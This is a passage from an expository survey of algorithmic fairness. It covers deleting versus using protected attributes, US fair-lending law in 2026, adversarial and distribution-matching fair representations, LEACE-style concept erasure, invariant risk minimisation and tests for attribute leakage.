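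Reid and O’Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn’t bliss*, show the same effect in a simulated hiring process. About a third of the applicants were women, and the model's only inputs were experience and gender. Women tended to have less experience, but many of those with less were as suitable as men with more. The model compensated by lowering men's scores. Removing gender from the inputs reduced women's share of the selected applicants from 27% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The model could no longer score a short work history differently for a woman who had taken leave and a man who had not.

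In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue more generally against removing the protected attribute. They hold that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction but not how they make it. Suppose a college has decided how many students to admit from each group. It will do best by choosing the applicants in each group with the highest predicted performance, and it can rank them more accurately if the model can interpret test scores differently for each group. In their college admissions example, including race increased both equity and efficiency.

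This argument holds only if the decision-maker wants equity and is legally allowed to set a different threshold for each group. A college that cared only about predicted grades could use the better model to admit fewer students from the disadvantaged group. The legal condition has become harder to meet because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

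### Training with the attribute and averaging over it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method between using the attribute and deleting it. The developer includes the attribute in training, so that the model attributes to it whatever belongs to it and doesn't load that effect onto the proxies. When predicting, the developer ignores the person's actual group and gives everyone the population average of the attribute. For a model that doesn't simply add up its inputs, this means calculating a prediction for each group and averaging:

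prediction(x) = share of A × f(x, A) + share of B × f(x, B)

Two people with the same other inputs then receive the same score.

In the bank's example, suppose that within each group the approval rate is 10 percentage points higher in the first postcode, perhaps because jobs there are more secure. The overall rates remain 60% for group A and 30% for group B.

| Model | First postcode | Second postcode | Gap between the groups' averages |
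|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group and postcode | A 62%, B 38% | A 52%, B 28% | 30 points |
| Uses postcode only | 57.2% | 32.8% | 14.6 |
| Trained with group, then averaged | 50% | 40% | 6 |
| Uses neither | 45% | 45% | 0 |

In the model that uses only postcode, the first postcode is worth 24.4 points. Of these, 10 are the effect of living there, and the other 14.4 come from what the postcode reveals about group. Averaging removes only the 14.4. Deleting the postcode too would close the gap completely but lose useful information. This is why Pope and Sydnor can say their method eliminates proxy effects while predicting better than a ban on the contentious inputs.

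The remaining gap of 6 points exists because more of group A lives where jobs are secure. The method can't determine whether that gap is acceptable, because that depends on the bank's obligations. It also doesn't help a group that a blind model misjudges. In the reoffending example, averaging over sex gives 46% for everyone, exactly as deletion did. Finally, the method preserves any label errors linked to the postcode itself, such as those of the strict branch.

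Other methods use the attribute in training for a different purpose, to equalise the groups' outcomes without looking at anyone's group when deciding. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised these methods in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). A model that has to close a gap without seeing group can do so only through proxies, this time in the disadvantaged group's favour. If the bank's model raised the scores of everyone in the second postcode, it would help the members of group A who live there and do nothing for the members of group B who live in the first. In the paper's hiring simulation, such a method favoured applicants with long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. The researchers argue that separate thresholds for each group reduce the gap by the same amount with less loss of accuracy.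 Separate thresholds also make it clearer what the decision-maker is doing, although the law may forbid them.

### A defence of deletion

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) dispute an assumption behind the case against unawareness, that a model with more inputs is noticeably more accurate. Model multiplicity means many models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still make different decisions about individuals.

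Changing decisions about people near the cut-off can greatly change a group's approval rate with little effect on accuracy. Suppose 10% of applicants each have a 48% chance of repaying, and all of them belong to a group that makes up half of all applicants. Refusing them is right 52% of the time and approving them is right 48% of the time, so approving them instead of refusing them lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4 percentage points. It raises the group's approval rate by 20 points.

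Including the protected attribute can push many people across the cut-off. Logistic regression, a common way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Group membership raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount. A reduction that lowers a 95% chance to 90% also lowers a 68% chance to 50%, because the curve is steepest in the middle, where the cut-off lies.

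Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with models that use census data from New York to predict who earns at least $50,000. A model that used education and sex selected men with an associate's degree, but selected women only if they had a master's degree. It selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. A model that used only education selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, and its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 70.0% for the first model.

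They then compared models with and without the attribute on two large US census datasets, one about income and one about employment, and on records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers. They used logistic regression and a more flexible method based on decision trees. The attribute was sex, race or citizenship, depending on the dataset. Deleting it never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes increased it. The gap in selection rates shrank by 15% to 80%. In the census data, it shrank by around 20% for race, which was less than for sex.

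An Austrian system for allocating job training was meant to exclude people with the lowest predicted chances of finding work. A published version of its model lowered women's scores and lowered them further for care obligations, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the excluded group. The system became the subject of a public and legal dispute, and Austria has not put it into use. Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they built a similar model from the Swiss records.

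| Model | Men excluded | Women excluded | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, without | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Decision trees, with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Decision trees, without | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

These results are good evidence that including an attribute needs a reason, and that greater accuracy is often a weak one. They are weaker evidence that deletion makes decisions fairer, because the measure is demographic parity, which counts any smaller gap between groups as an improvement. In the earlier example, if a judge detained every defendant with a predicted risk above 40%, deleting sex would close the gap between men and women because the women would be detained too. Höltgen and Oliver didn't compare deletion with other remedies. They warn against deleting attributes by default, for instance in health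 care, and recommend testing a model with and without the attribute.

Their findings are compatible with Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring simulation. The effect of deleting the attribute depends on how the groups' recorded outcomes compare among people who are alike in the other inputs. If the disadvantaged group does worse in that comparison, as women did in the New York income data, a model given the attribute will score its members lower, and deleting the attribute tends to narrow the gap. In the hiring simulation, women did better than men with the same experience, so including the attribute raised their relative scores and deleting it widened the gap.

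### Audits need the attribute that the model ignores

Testing both versions of a model requires knowing each person's group, but a developer can remove race from the inputs and keep it in a separate file for testing. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical imaging datasets include patients' self-reported race so that developers can run these audits. EU law now allows developers to process such data under the conditions of Article 4a.

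US lenders often estimate race from names and addresses because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, limits the collection of some protected information and requires it only in certain cases (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). These estimates can be misleading. If an auditor of the bank above assigned people to groups by postcode, they would measure a gap of 54% − 36% = 18 percentage points in past approvals, when the true gap is 30.

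### US law in late 2026

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification, whatever the intention. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with performing the job.

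A lender that feeds race into its credit model risks a claim of disparate treatment, even if it does so to correct an error that hurts Black applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that government bodies that classify people by race or sex face heightened scrutiny from the courts, though they may sometimes justify the classification. Deleting the attribute removes this direct use, but it is no defence against a claim of disparate impact, under which the postcode model would need a business justification. Even a justified practice can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory results, so the existence of many equally accurate models can matter in court.

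The federal government has now abandoned much of the second doctrine, disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then published a rule in April 2026 that took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Regulation B had allowed disparate-impact claims since the 1970s, but it now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise them. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been one lawful way to use an attribute in a group's favour.

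The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits but, unlike the laws on employment and housing, has no wording about the effects of a practice. It also raises the concern that fear of liability leads lenders to consider protected traits when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents cited congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed the *Griggs* approach, and argued that claims based on effects matter more as lenders adopt AI. Some supporters replied that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy. On that view, the bank would still break the law if it chose postcode because it reveals race, but not if its model used postcode because it predicts repayment.

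*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. The courts have not yet settled the matter. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

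The doctrine survives elsewhere, since the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment and housing, and its reading of the housing law extends to home loans. Those statutes remain law even if an agency declines to enforce them. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. One industry group told the CFPB that, because of such laws, lenders will still have to examine how their neutral policies affect different groups.

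## Training a model to ignore a protected attribute

Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs does not constrain its output, which can still be linked to the attribute through proxies. In training for invariance, the developer keeps the attribute in the training data, measures how strongly the model depends on it, and penalises that dependence. The resulting model varies a good deal with how the developer defines dependence.

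### Four meanings of invariance

The simplest meaning of ignoring a protected attribute is that the model's score is statistically independent of it, so knowing someone's score doesn't help predict their group. For yes-or-no decisions, this is called demographic parity. A developer can instead require independence among people with the same true outcome, which is called equalised odds. The score may then reveal something about a person's group, but no more than the outcome would. In the lending example, where 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay, a perfect prediction of repayment satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity.

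Psychologists who design tests use an older idea, measurement invariance. A score should depend on the trait the test measures and not on the group of the person who takes it:

P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait)

Two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic should be equally likely to answer a question on an arithmetic test correctly. A question about cricket scores fails this condition if boys are more likely than girls to know the rules of cricket. Groups may still differ in their average scores, as long as the difference comes from arithmetic ability.

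Measurement invariance has the same form as equalised odds, with the trait in place of the recorded outcome. When labels are wrong, a model can satisfy one and fail the other. A model that perfectly reproduces the strict bank branch's records satisfies equalised odds when judged by those records. It fails measurement invariance, because reliable borrowers have a one-in-three chance of a low score in group B and no chance of one in group A. Measurement invariance is hard to check because nobody observes the trait. Psychologists estimate the trait from answers to many questions, which works only if most of the questions are fair.

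In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a fourth meaning, which concerns individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. It must stay the same even after accounting for other things that might have changed as a result, such as where the person lived or went to school.

### Predictions that would have been the same in another group

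Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than other people. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group.

To put numbers on this, suppose that a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 3 if they belong to group B. A driver from group B has a liking of 5. One can work out what would have happened in group A in three steps:

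1. Infer the background factor from the facts. The driver's aggressiveness is 5 − 3 = 2.
2. Change the group from B to A and leave the aggressiveness alone.
3. Recalculate everything that the group affects. The driver's liking for red would have been 2.

An insurer that bases its price on aggressiveness would charge this driver the same in either case. But the insurer needs to know the driver's group to calculate aggressiveness, since a liking of 5 could also belong to a much more aggressive driver from group A. The model therefore has to use the protected attribute to be invariant to it. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method would not help, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone.

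Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. For race and sex, the data may contain few or no such variables. The alternative is to estimate background factors, which requires a causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables affect which others.

The researchers tested two such models on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from an entrance test and earlier grades. One model assumed that a hidden factor, the student's knowledge, affects all the scores and is unrelated to race and sex. The other split each score into an effect of race and sex and a remainder specific to the student, and used only the remainders. The typical error was 0.929 with the knowledge model and 0.918 with the remainders, compared with 0.894 when the researchers only left out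 race and sex and 0.873 when they used all the data.

Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responds to a paper that called the two "basically" the same. A prediction made only from background factors that are unrelated to group, as in the law school models, satisfies both. But parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule about averages permits strong discrimination against half the members of a group if equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half balances it.

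The greater weakness is that data cannot confirm the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not identify the right one. If a liking for red were correlated with aggressiveness in group A but not in group B, the insurer's subtraction would give the wrong price, and the insurer could not detect the mistake from its records of car colours. A developer who uses this definition has to defend the model's assumptions on other grounds.

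### Adding a penalty to the training objective

The two statistical definitions need no causal model, and most training methods aim at one of them. They add a term to standard training:

objective = prediction loss + λ × dependence on the protected attribute

The weight λ sets how much the gap between the groups' approval rates counts relative to the loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.430 and 0.455, so training selects the first, more accurate model. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.550 and 0.475, so it selects the second. The totals are equal at λ = 0.2, where the second model's extra loss of 0.05 equals λ times the 0.25 reduction in the gap. With a very large λ, the best model may be one that gives everyone the same score. No formula gives the right λ, so developers usually train with many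 values and choose among the results.

The penalty can apply to the output or to the representation. Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced penalties on the representation in 2013. Their method, as described in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015), gave each person a probability of belonging to each of several clusters. Training chose the clusters so that they helped to predict the outcome but carried no information about the protected attribute. One attraction of this approach is that a hospital could publish fair representations of its patients, and other people could then train models on them without taking any precautions against bias.

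Clusters describe people crudely, and photographs even more crudely. Edwards and Storkey replaced them with a neural network trained with separate weights on prediction loss, the representation's dependence on the protected attribute, and the error of another network that reconstructs the original input from the representation. A developer with only one task in mind can set the reconstruction weight to zero, but must keep it if the representation is meant for many tasks, because training otherwise discards whatever the first task doesn't use.

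### Training against an adversary

To penalise dependence, one has to measure it. Edwards and Storkey did so by training a second model, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the representation. If even a good adversary does no better than chance, the representation presumably contains little information about the attribute. Training goes through the following steps for each batch of examples:

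1. The encoder, a neural network, turns each applicant's file into a representation.
2. The predictor estimates from the representation whether the applicant will repay, and the adversary estimates the applicant's group.
3. The training program adjusts the adversary to reduce its errors, with the encoder and predictor fixed.
4. On the next batch, it adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the prediction loss and increase the adversary's errors, with the adversary fixed.

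Both kinds of adjustment follow a gradient, a list of how much each adjustable number affects the loss. Another version updates all three networks at once. It reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the encoder, so the calculation that improves the adversary also makes a person's group harder to predict from the encoder's output. After training, the developer discards the adversary. Training requires knowing each person's group, but the finished model doesn't need this information to make decisions.

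Edwards and Storkey compared adversarial training with Zemel and colleagues' method on two datasets. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult income data and race in hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes cases. They tried 100 random settings of each method on five random divisions of the data. Adversarial training balanced accuracy and parity better for most of the relative weights they gave the two. Increasing the weight on dependence narrowed the parity gap up to a point, then had little effect.

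Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, worked out what the adversary's success says about fairness. They score it by

adversary's score = share of group A it identifies + share of group B it identifies − 1

An adversary that always guesses "group A" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, however large group A is. With an ordinary loss, it would look successful if 95% of the people in the dataset belonged to group A.

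The best adversary's score is an upper limit on the parity gap of any yes-or-no decision rule that uses the representation, because any such rule can also be used to guess groups. The lending model approved 62% of group A and 28% of group B. An adversary could guess "A" for everyone the model approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. It would be right about 62% of group A and 72% of group B, so its score would be 0.62 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.34, exactly the parity gap. The best adversary does at least as well. If training lowers the best score to 0.05, no rule built on that representation can have a parity gap above 5 percentage points. In practice, the developer has only the adversary that training found, and a better one may exist.

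### Giving the adversary the true outcome

Madras and colleagues showed that one change to the adversary's inputs changes the fairness criterion. Suppose the representation is a perfect prediction of repayment. An adversary can guess "A" for those who will repay and "B" for the rest, and it will be correct for 60% of group A and 70% of group B, a score of 0.30. Training would therefore penalise a perfect prediction, as expected of an objective that aims at demographic parity.

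If the adversary also receives each person's true outcome, a representation that perfectly predicts repayment gives it no new information. Everyone who repaid has the same representation, so any gain in the adversary's accuracy on one group is matched by an equal loss on the other. The same is true of those who defaulted. The adversary's score, which now adds up its success within each outcome, is therefore zero, and the perfect prediction incurs no penalty. An adversary that receives the outcome can succeed only by finding differences between the groups among people with the same outcome, which equalised odds forbids. Madras and colleagues prove that its best score limits the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Limiting the comparison to one outcome gives equal opportunity instead.

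In tests on the Adult data, the adversary designed for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the researchers required small gaps on that criterion, but did so less consistently when they allowed larger gaps.

They also tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. Using insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, they trained an encoder with age over 70 as the protected attribute, then trained ordinary models on its representations to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. The combined gap in error rates averaged 0.16, compared with 0.26 for models trained directly on the records, and was the smallest among the five methods tested on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary that saw only the model's output and the true outcome did not produce this benefit, which is a good reason to penalise the representation if other people will use it.

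### Why adversaries are unstable

Standard training minimizes a single loss, but adversarial training sets an encoder and an adversary against each other, and they may never settle into a stable solution. Edwards and Storkey describe the difficulty as keeping the two balanced. If the adversary is too good, small changes to the representation barely affect its errors, so its gradient gives the encoder little guidance. If the adversary is too poor, its errors contain no useful information. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy was too high (for example, above 90%) and pausing the encoder when that accuracy was too low (below 60%), which sometimes helped.

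Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, also found a flaw in training the encoder to make the adversary wrong about a person's group. With two groups, an adversary that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, since anyone can reverse its answers. They instead trained the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, which for two groups means a probability of one half for each. This version did better than the older ones on most of their tasks. Training the encoder also no longer requires knowing anyone's group, though training the adversary still does.

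### Matching the groups' distributions

Another method compares the groups' representations directly, without an adversary. A common penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two groups' averages for many functions of the representation. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Alloula and colleagues used a simpler, related penalty, the distance between the average representations of frontal and side X-rays.

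The variational fair autoencoder (Christos Louizos and colleagues, 2015) adds this penalty to an autoencoder, which compresses an input into a representation and reconstructs the input from it. The reconstructing network also receives the person's group, so it relies less on the representation for that information. Fair normalizing flows (Mislav Balunović and colleagues, 2022) train a separate reversible encoder for each group, which makes it possible to calculate how far apart the groups' distributions are. But the operator has to know every applicant's group to choose the encoder.

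Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, avoid both the adversary and the separate encoders. They fix a target in advance, the standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and penalise each group's distance from it. Two groups that both match the target also match each other. Since the target never moves, training lowers a single quantity, as standard training does. The full method compares whole distributions at randomly chosen points, and the number of points it needs grows quickly with the size of the representation. A cheaper version uses only each group's mean and variance:

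penalty for a group = variance + mean² − 1 − log(variance)

The penalty for each number in the representation is zero when a group's values have mean 0 and variance 1. A group with mean 0.5 and variance 1 adds 0.25, and one with mean 0 and variance 2 adds about 0.31. The program sums the penalties across all the numbers in the representation. It needs group labels only during training.

On the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, the full method was 74.6% accurate and the version that needs less computation was 74.2% accurate, compared with 72.0% for the variational fair autoencoder and 69.0% for a trivial baseline. A network trained afterwards to predict sex from either representation did no better than chance. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of greater accuracy, and the researchers warn that the full method works less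 well with large representations. The claim of greater simplicity is better supported because it follows from the design.

Matching the groups' average representations takes less computation and also has a guarantee. If the averages are equal, the best logistic regression for predicting group ignores the representation. The representation may still contain information about the attribute, but in a form that a linear last layer cannot use.

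### Erasing an attribute from a finished model

The same fact about averages lets a developer edit the representations of a model that someone else has trained. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses to separate the groups, and trains another classifier on what remains. One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each contain part of the information about the attribute.

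Each round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) also removes information other than the protected attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the direction between the groups' averages, was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at stopping linear classifiers from predicting the attribute, and changed the rest of the representation less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps the repeated rounds but replaces the linear classifier with a neural network to remove non-linear information as well.

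*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, settled what linear erasure requires. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give the group's average member. If the groups' averages are equal, every linear classifier gives them equal average scores, and none can predict group with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual (convex) losses. The reverse also holds, so equal averages are both sufficient and necessary. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, the paper finds the one that changes the representations least on average:

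new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average over everyone. W rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P picks out the part that is correlated with the protected attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The developer calculates all four from data with group labels, and can then apply the edit to anyone, even if their group is unknown.

For example, each applicant might be described by two numbers, which average (1, 0) in group A and (−1, 0) in group B. If the first number minus the second is +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, a linear classifier can identify the groups perfectly.

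| Applicant | Original | After LEACE | After setting the first number to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Group A, second | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Group B, first | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Group B, second | (−3, −2) | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) |

The group averages differ only in the first number, so LEACE changes only that number. It replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second number, which here is the second number itself. Both groups' averages become (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero would also make the averages equal, but it would change that number by 3 for two of the applicants, while LEACE changes it by 1 for everyone. The mean squared change is 1 with LEACE and 5 with zeroing. An existing model that scored applicants by the first number alone would still rank them sensibly after LEACE, but would give everyone a score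 of zero if that number were set to zero.

In this example the groups end up identical, but LEACE guarantees only that their averages will be equal. If group A had ended at (3, 3) and (−3, −3) and group B at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the averages would match, but distance from the centre would still identify everyone's group. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the edit.

With real models, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When the researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. RLACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as a contest between a linear predictor and a projection, erased gender almost as well as LEACE but took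 about a hundred times as long.

They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. The typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they trained a new profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose again to 15.8 points. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because equal averages over all men and all women do not imply equal treatment of male and female nurses.

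### Erasing within each outcome

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that hiding group membership on average conflicts with hiding it among people with the same outcome. Suppose a score gives 10 to everyone who repays and 0 to everyone who defaults. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay, the average scores are 6 and 3. Adding 3 to every score in group B can equalise the averages, but group B's members then score 3 higher than group A's members with the same outcome. The score also separates repayers from defaulters less well, because the gap between a group A borrower who repays and a group B borrower who defaults shrinks from 10 to 7.

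He and colleagues show that no edit can avoid this. If the outcome and the attribute are related, a representation that still predicts the outcome linearly cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each outcome. Their version of LEACE equalises the group averages among people who repaid and among people who defaulted, but leaves the overall averages unequal. It differs from LEACE in the same way that an adversary given the true outcome differs from one without it. The developer needs to know everyone's group and outcome to calculate the edit, but not to apply it.

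A test of the new version used 19,237 chest X-rays. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that a linear model lost under LEACE, without revealing appreciably more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

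### Training on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual fairness has a training method of its own, which works best with text. The developer copies each example, changes the signs of the protected attribute, for instance by turning "he" into "she" and "Peter" into "Petra", and penalises any difference between the model's two outputs:

objective = prediction loss + λ × (output for original − output for copy)²

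Making a copy of a person's file with the protected attribute swapped requires no group labels if a simple rule can make the swap. But the copy must credibly show what the file would have looked like if the person had belonged to the other group. If Peter had been Petra, the CV might also have listed a different sport, a different degree or a year of parental leave, and swapping the name changes none of these. A model can score both CVs in such a pair the same and still mark down every applicant who played netball, a sport played mostly by women.

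Kusner and colleagues regard experiments that change only the name on a job application as interventions on perceived race, which is one aspect of race. That may be the right aspect for a recruiter worried about prejudice against names. To go beyond changing names, the developer needs a causal model, or a text or image generator that has learned something equivalent.

### Invariance across environments

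The last method looks for relationships that stay the same in different circumstances, and it need not use the protected attribute. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) start from data that the developer has divided into environments, such as hospitals or bank branches. They look for a representation for which the same last layer is best in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that people with the same representation have the same average outcome in every environment.

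Their practical version multiplies the model's outputs by a number w, starting at 1, and checks whether a slightly different w would reduce the loss in any environment. If it would, the model is not the best one there, and it incurs a penalty:

objective = sum over environments of [loss + λ × (rate at which the loss changes with w, at w = 1)²]

One of their test cases uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to predict whether a digit is labelled as 5 or more, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Standard training on the combined data favours colour, which matches the label 85% of the time, over shape, which matches it 75% of the time. In the test images, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The change from 80% to 90% between training environments is the clue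 that colour is unreliable, whereas shape matches the label 75% of the time in both.

The environments therefore have to differ in informative ways, so two random halves of one dataset would be useless. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones if there are enough training environments, and larger representations require more. They have no such proof for neural networks, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

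If customers at one bank branch have more debt than those at another, matching distributions would remove debt from the representation, whereas invariant risk minimisation can keep it if debt affects repayment in the same way at every branch. The method can discard postcode if it predicts repayment well at one branch and badly at another, but it keeps postcode if it predicts repayment equally well at every branch, however much it reveals about race. If a developer instead treats demographic groups as the environments, the method aims for a given score to correspond to the same chance of repayment in every group, which is incompatible with demographic parity when repayment rates differ between groups.

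## Testing whether the attribute has really been removed

A representation can still reveal people's groups even when the adversary used in training does no better than chance at guessing them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet's deleted emoji was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to guess the writer's race from the representation. Half the tweets came from each racial group, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its representations. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time on the same test tweets and 59.7% of the time on tweets that had played no part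 in the adversarial training.

They repeated the test with other attributes and a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table shows how often the new classifier was right. The adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in every case.

| Task | Attribute | Trained without an adversary | Trained with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
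| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage about race in the emoji task, but less than a quarter of the leakage about gender and age.

The adversary's failure is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed, and one likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose an encoder gives everyone in group A a positive number and everyone in group B a negative one. Once the adversary learns this, the encoder swaps the signs. If the swaps continue, the adversary may be wrong as often as it is right, even though anyone who froze the encoder at any moment could identify every person's group.

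Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the emoji task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could not learn the task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the leakage. The new classifiers consistently guessed the writer's race correctly for some tweets, which contained rarer words than the others. Elazar and Goldberg therefore suspect that such words appear too seldom in adversarial training to be neutralised.

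### How to read a leakage test

The same test works for any method of removal. The developer freezes the representation, trains a new classifier to predict the attribute from it, and measures the classifier's accuracy on people who were not in its training data. The developer then compares that accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. If 70% of a bank's applicants belong to group A, a classifier that is right 70% of the time may have learned nothing. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem because random guessing gives 0.5 regardless of group sizes.

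The size of the test set matters too. By the standard-error formula given earlier, chance typically moves an accuracy of 50% by 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 independent cases, but by 3.5 points on 200. An accuracy of 56% would therefore be strong evidence of leakage on 10,000 cases but weak evidence on 200.

Tweets by the same person are not independent, however, and Elazar and Goldberg's data on gender and age came from only 436 users. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) re-examined the results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the classifiers were still right 53% to 54% of the time on tweets by users who were not in the training data, but did little or no better than chance on most other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews. The same drop occurred for networks trained without an adversary, where accuracy on age fell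 from 68% to about 50%. The classifiers seem to have learned clues that happened to separate the groups in one sample.

This is a good reason to test for leakage on new people and new sources. It does not show that the other collections were free of leakage, since a classifier trained on blogs might find different clues in them. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they say their results leave open whether adversarial training is a good remedy.

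The choice of classifier also affects the result. LEACE, for example, is designed to make linear classifiers fail, so only a non-linear one can provide new information after it is applied. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used five classifiers, from logistic regression to neural networks, and reported the result from the most successful one. With fair normalizing flows at their strongest setting, the best classifier's AUC was 0.52 to 0.58 on five datasets of facts about people or communities. On two chest X-ray tasks it was 0.62 and 0.64, down from 0.98 with standard training.

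A representation can also pass the test overall but fail it among people with the same outcome. Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the high-earning women from the Adult data. On this version, the flows reduced the overall AUC for sex from 0.93 to 0.58, but a classifier could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.85 in one of the two income classes. A developer who wants equalised odds therefore has to run the test separately for each outcome group.

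### Why a network may lose no information

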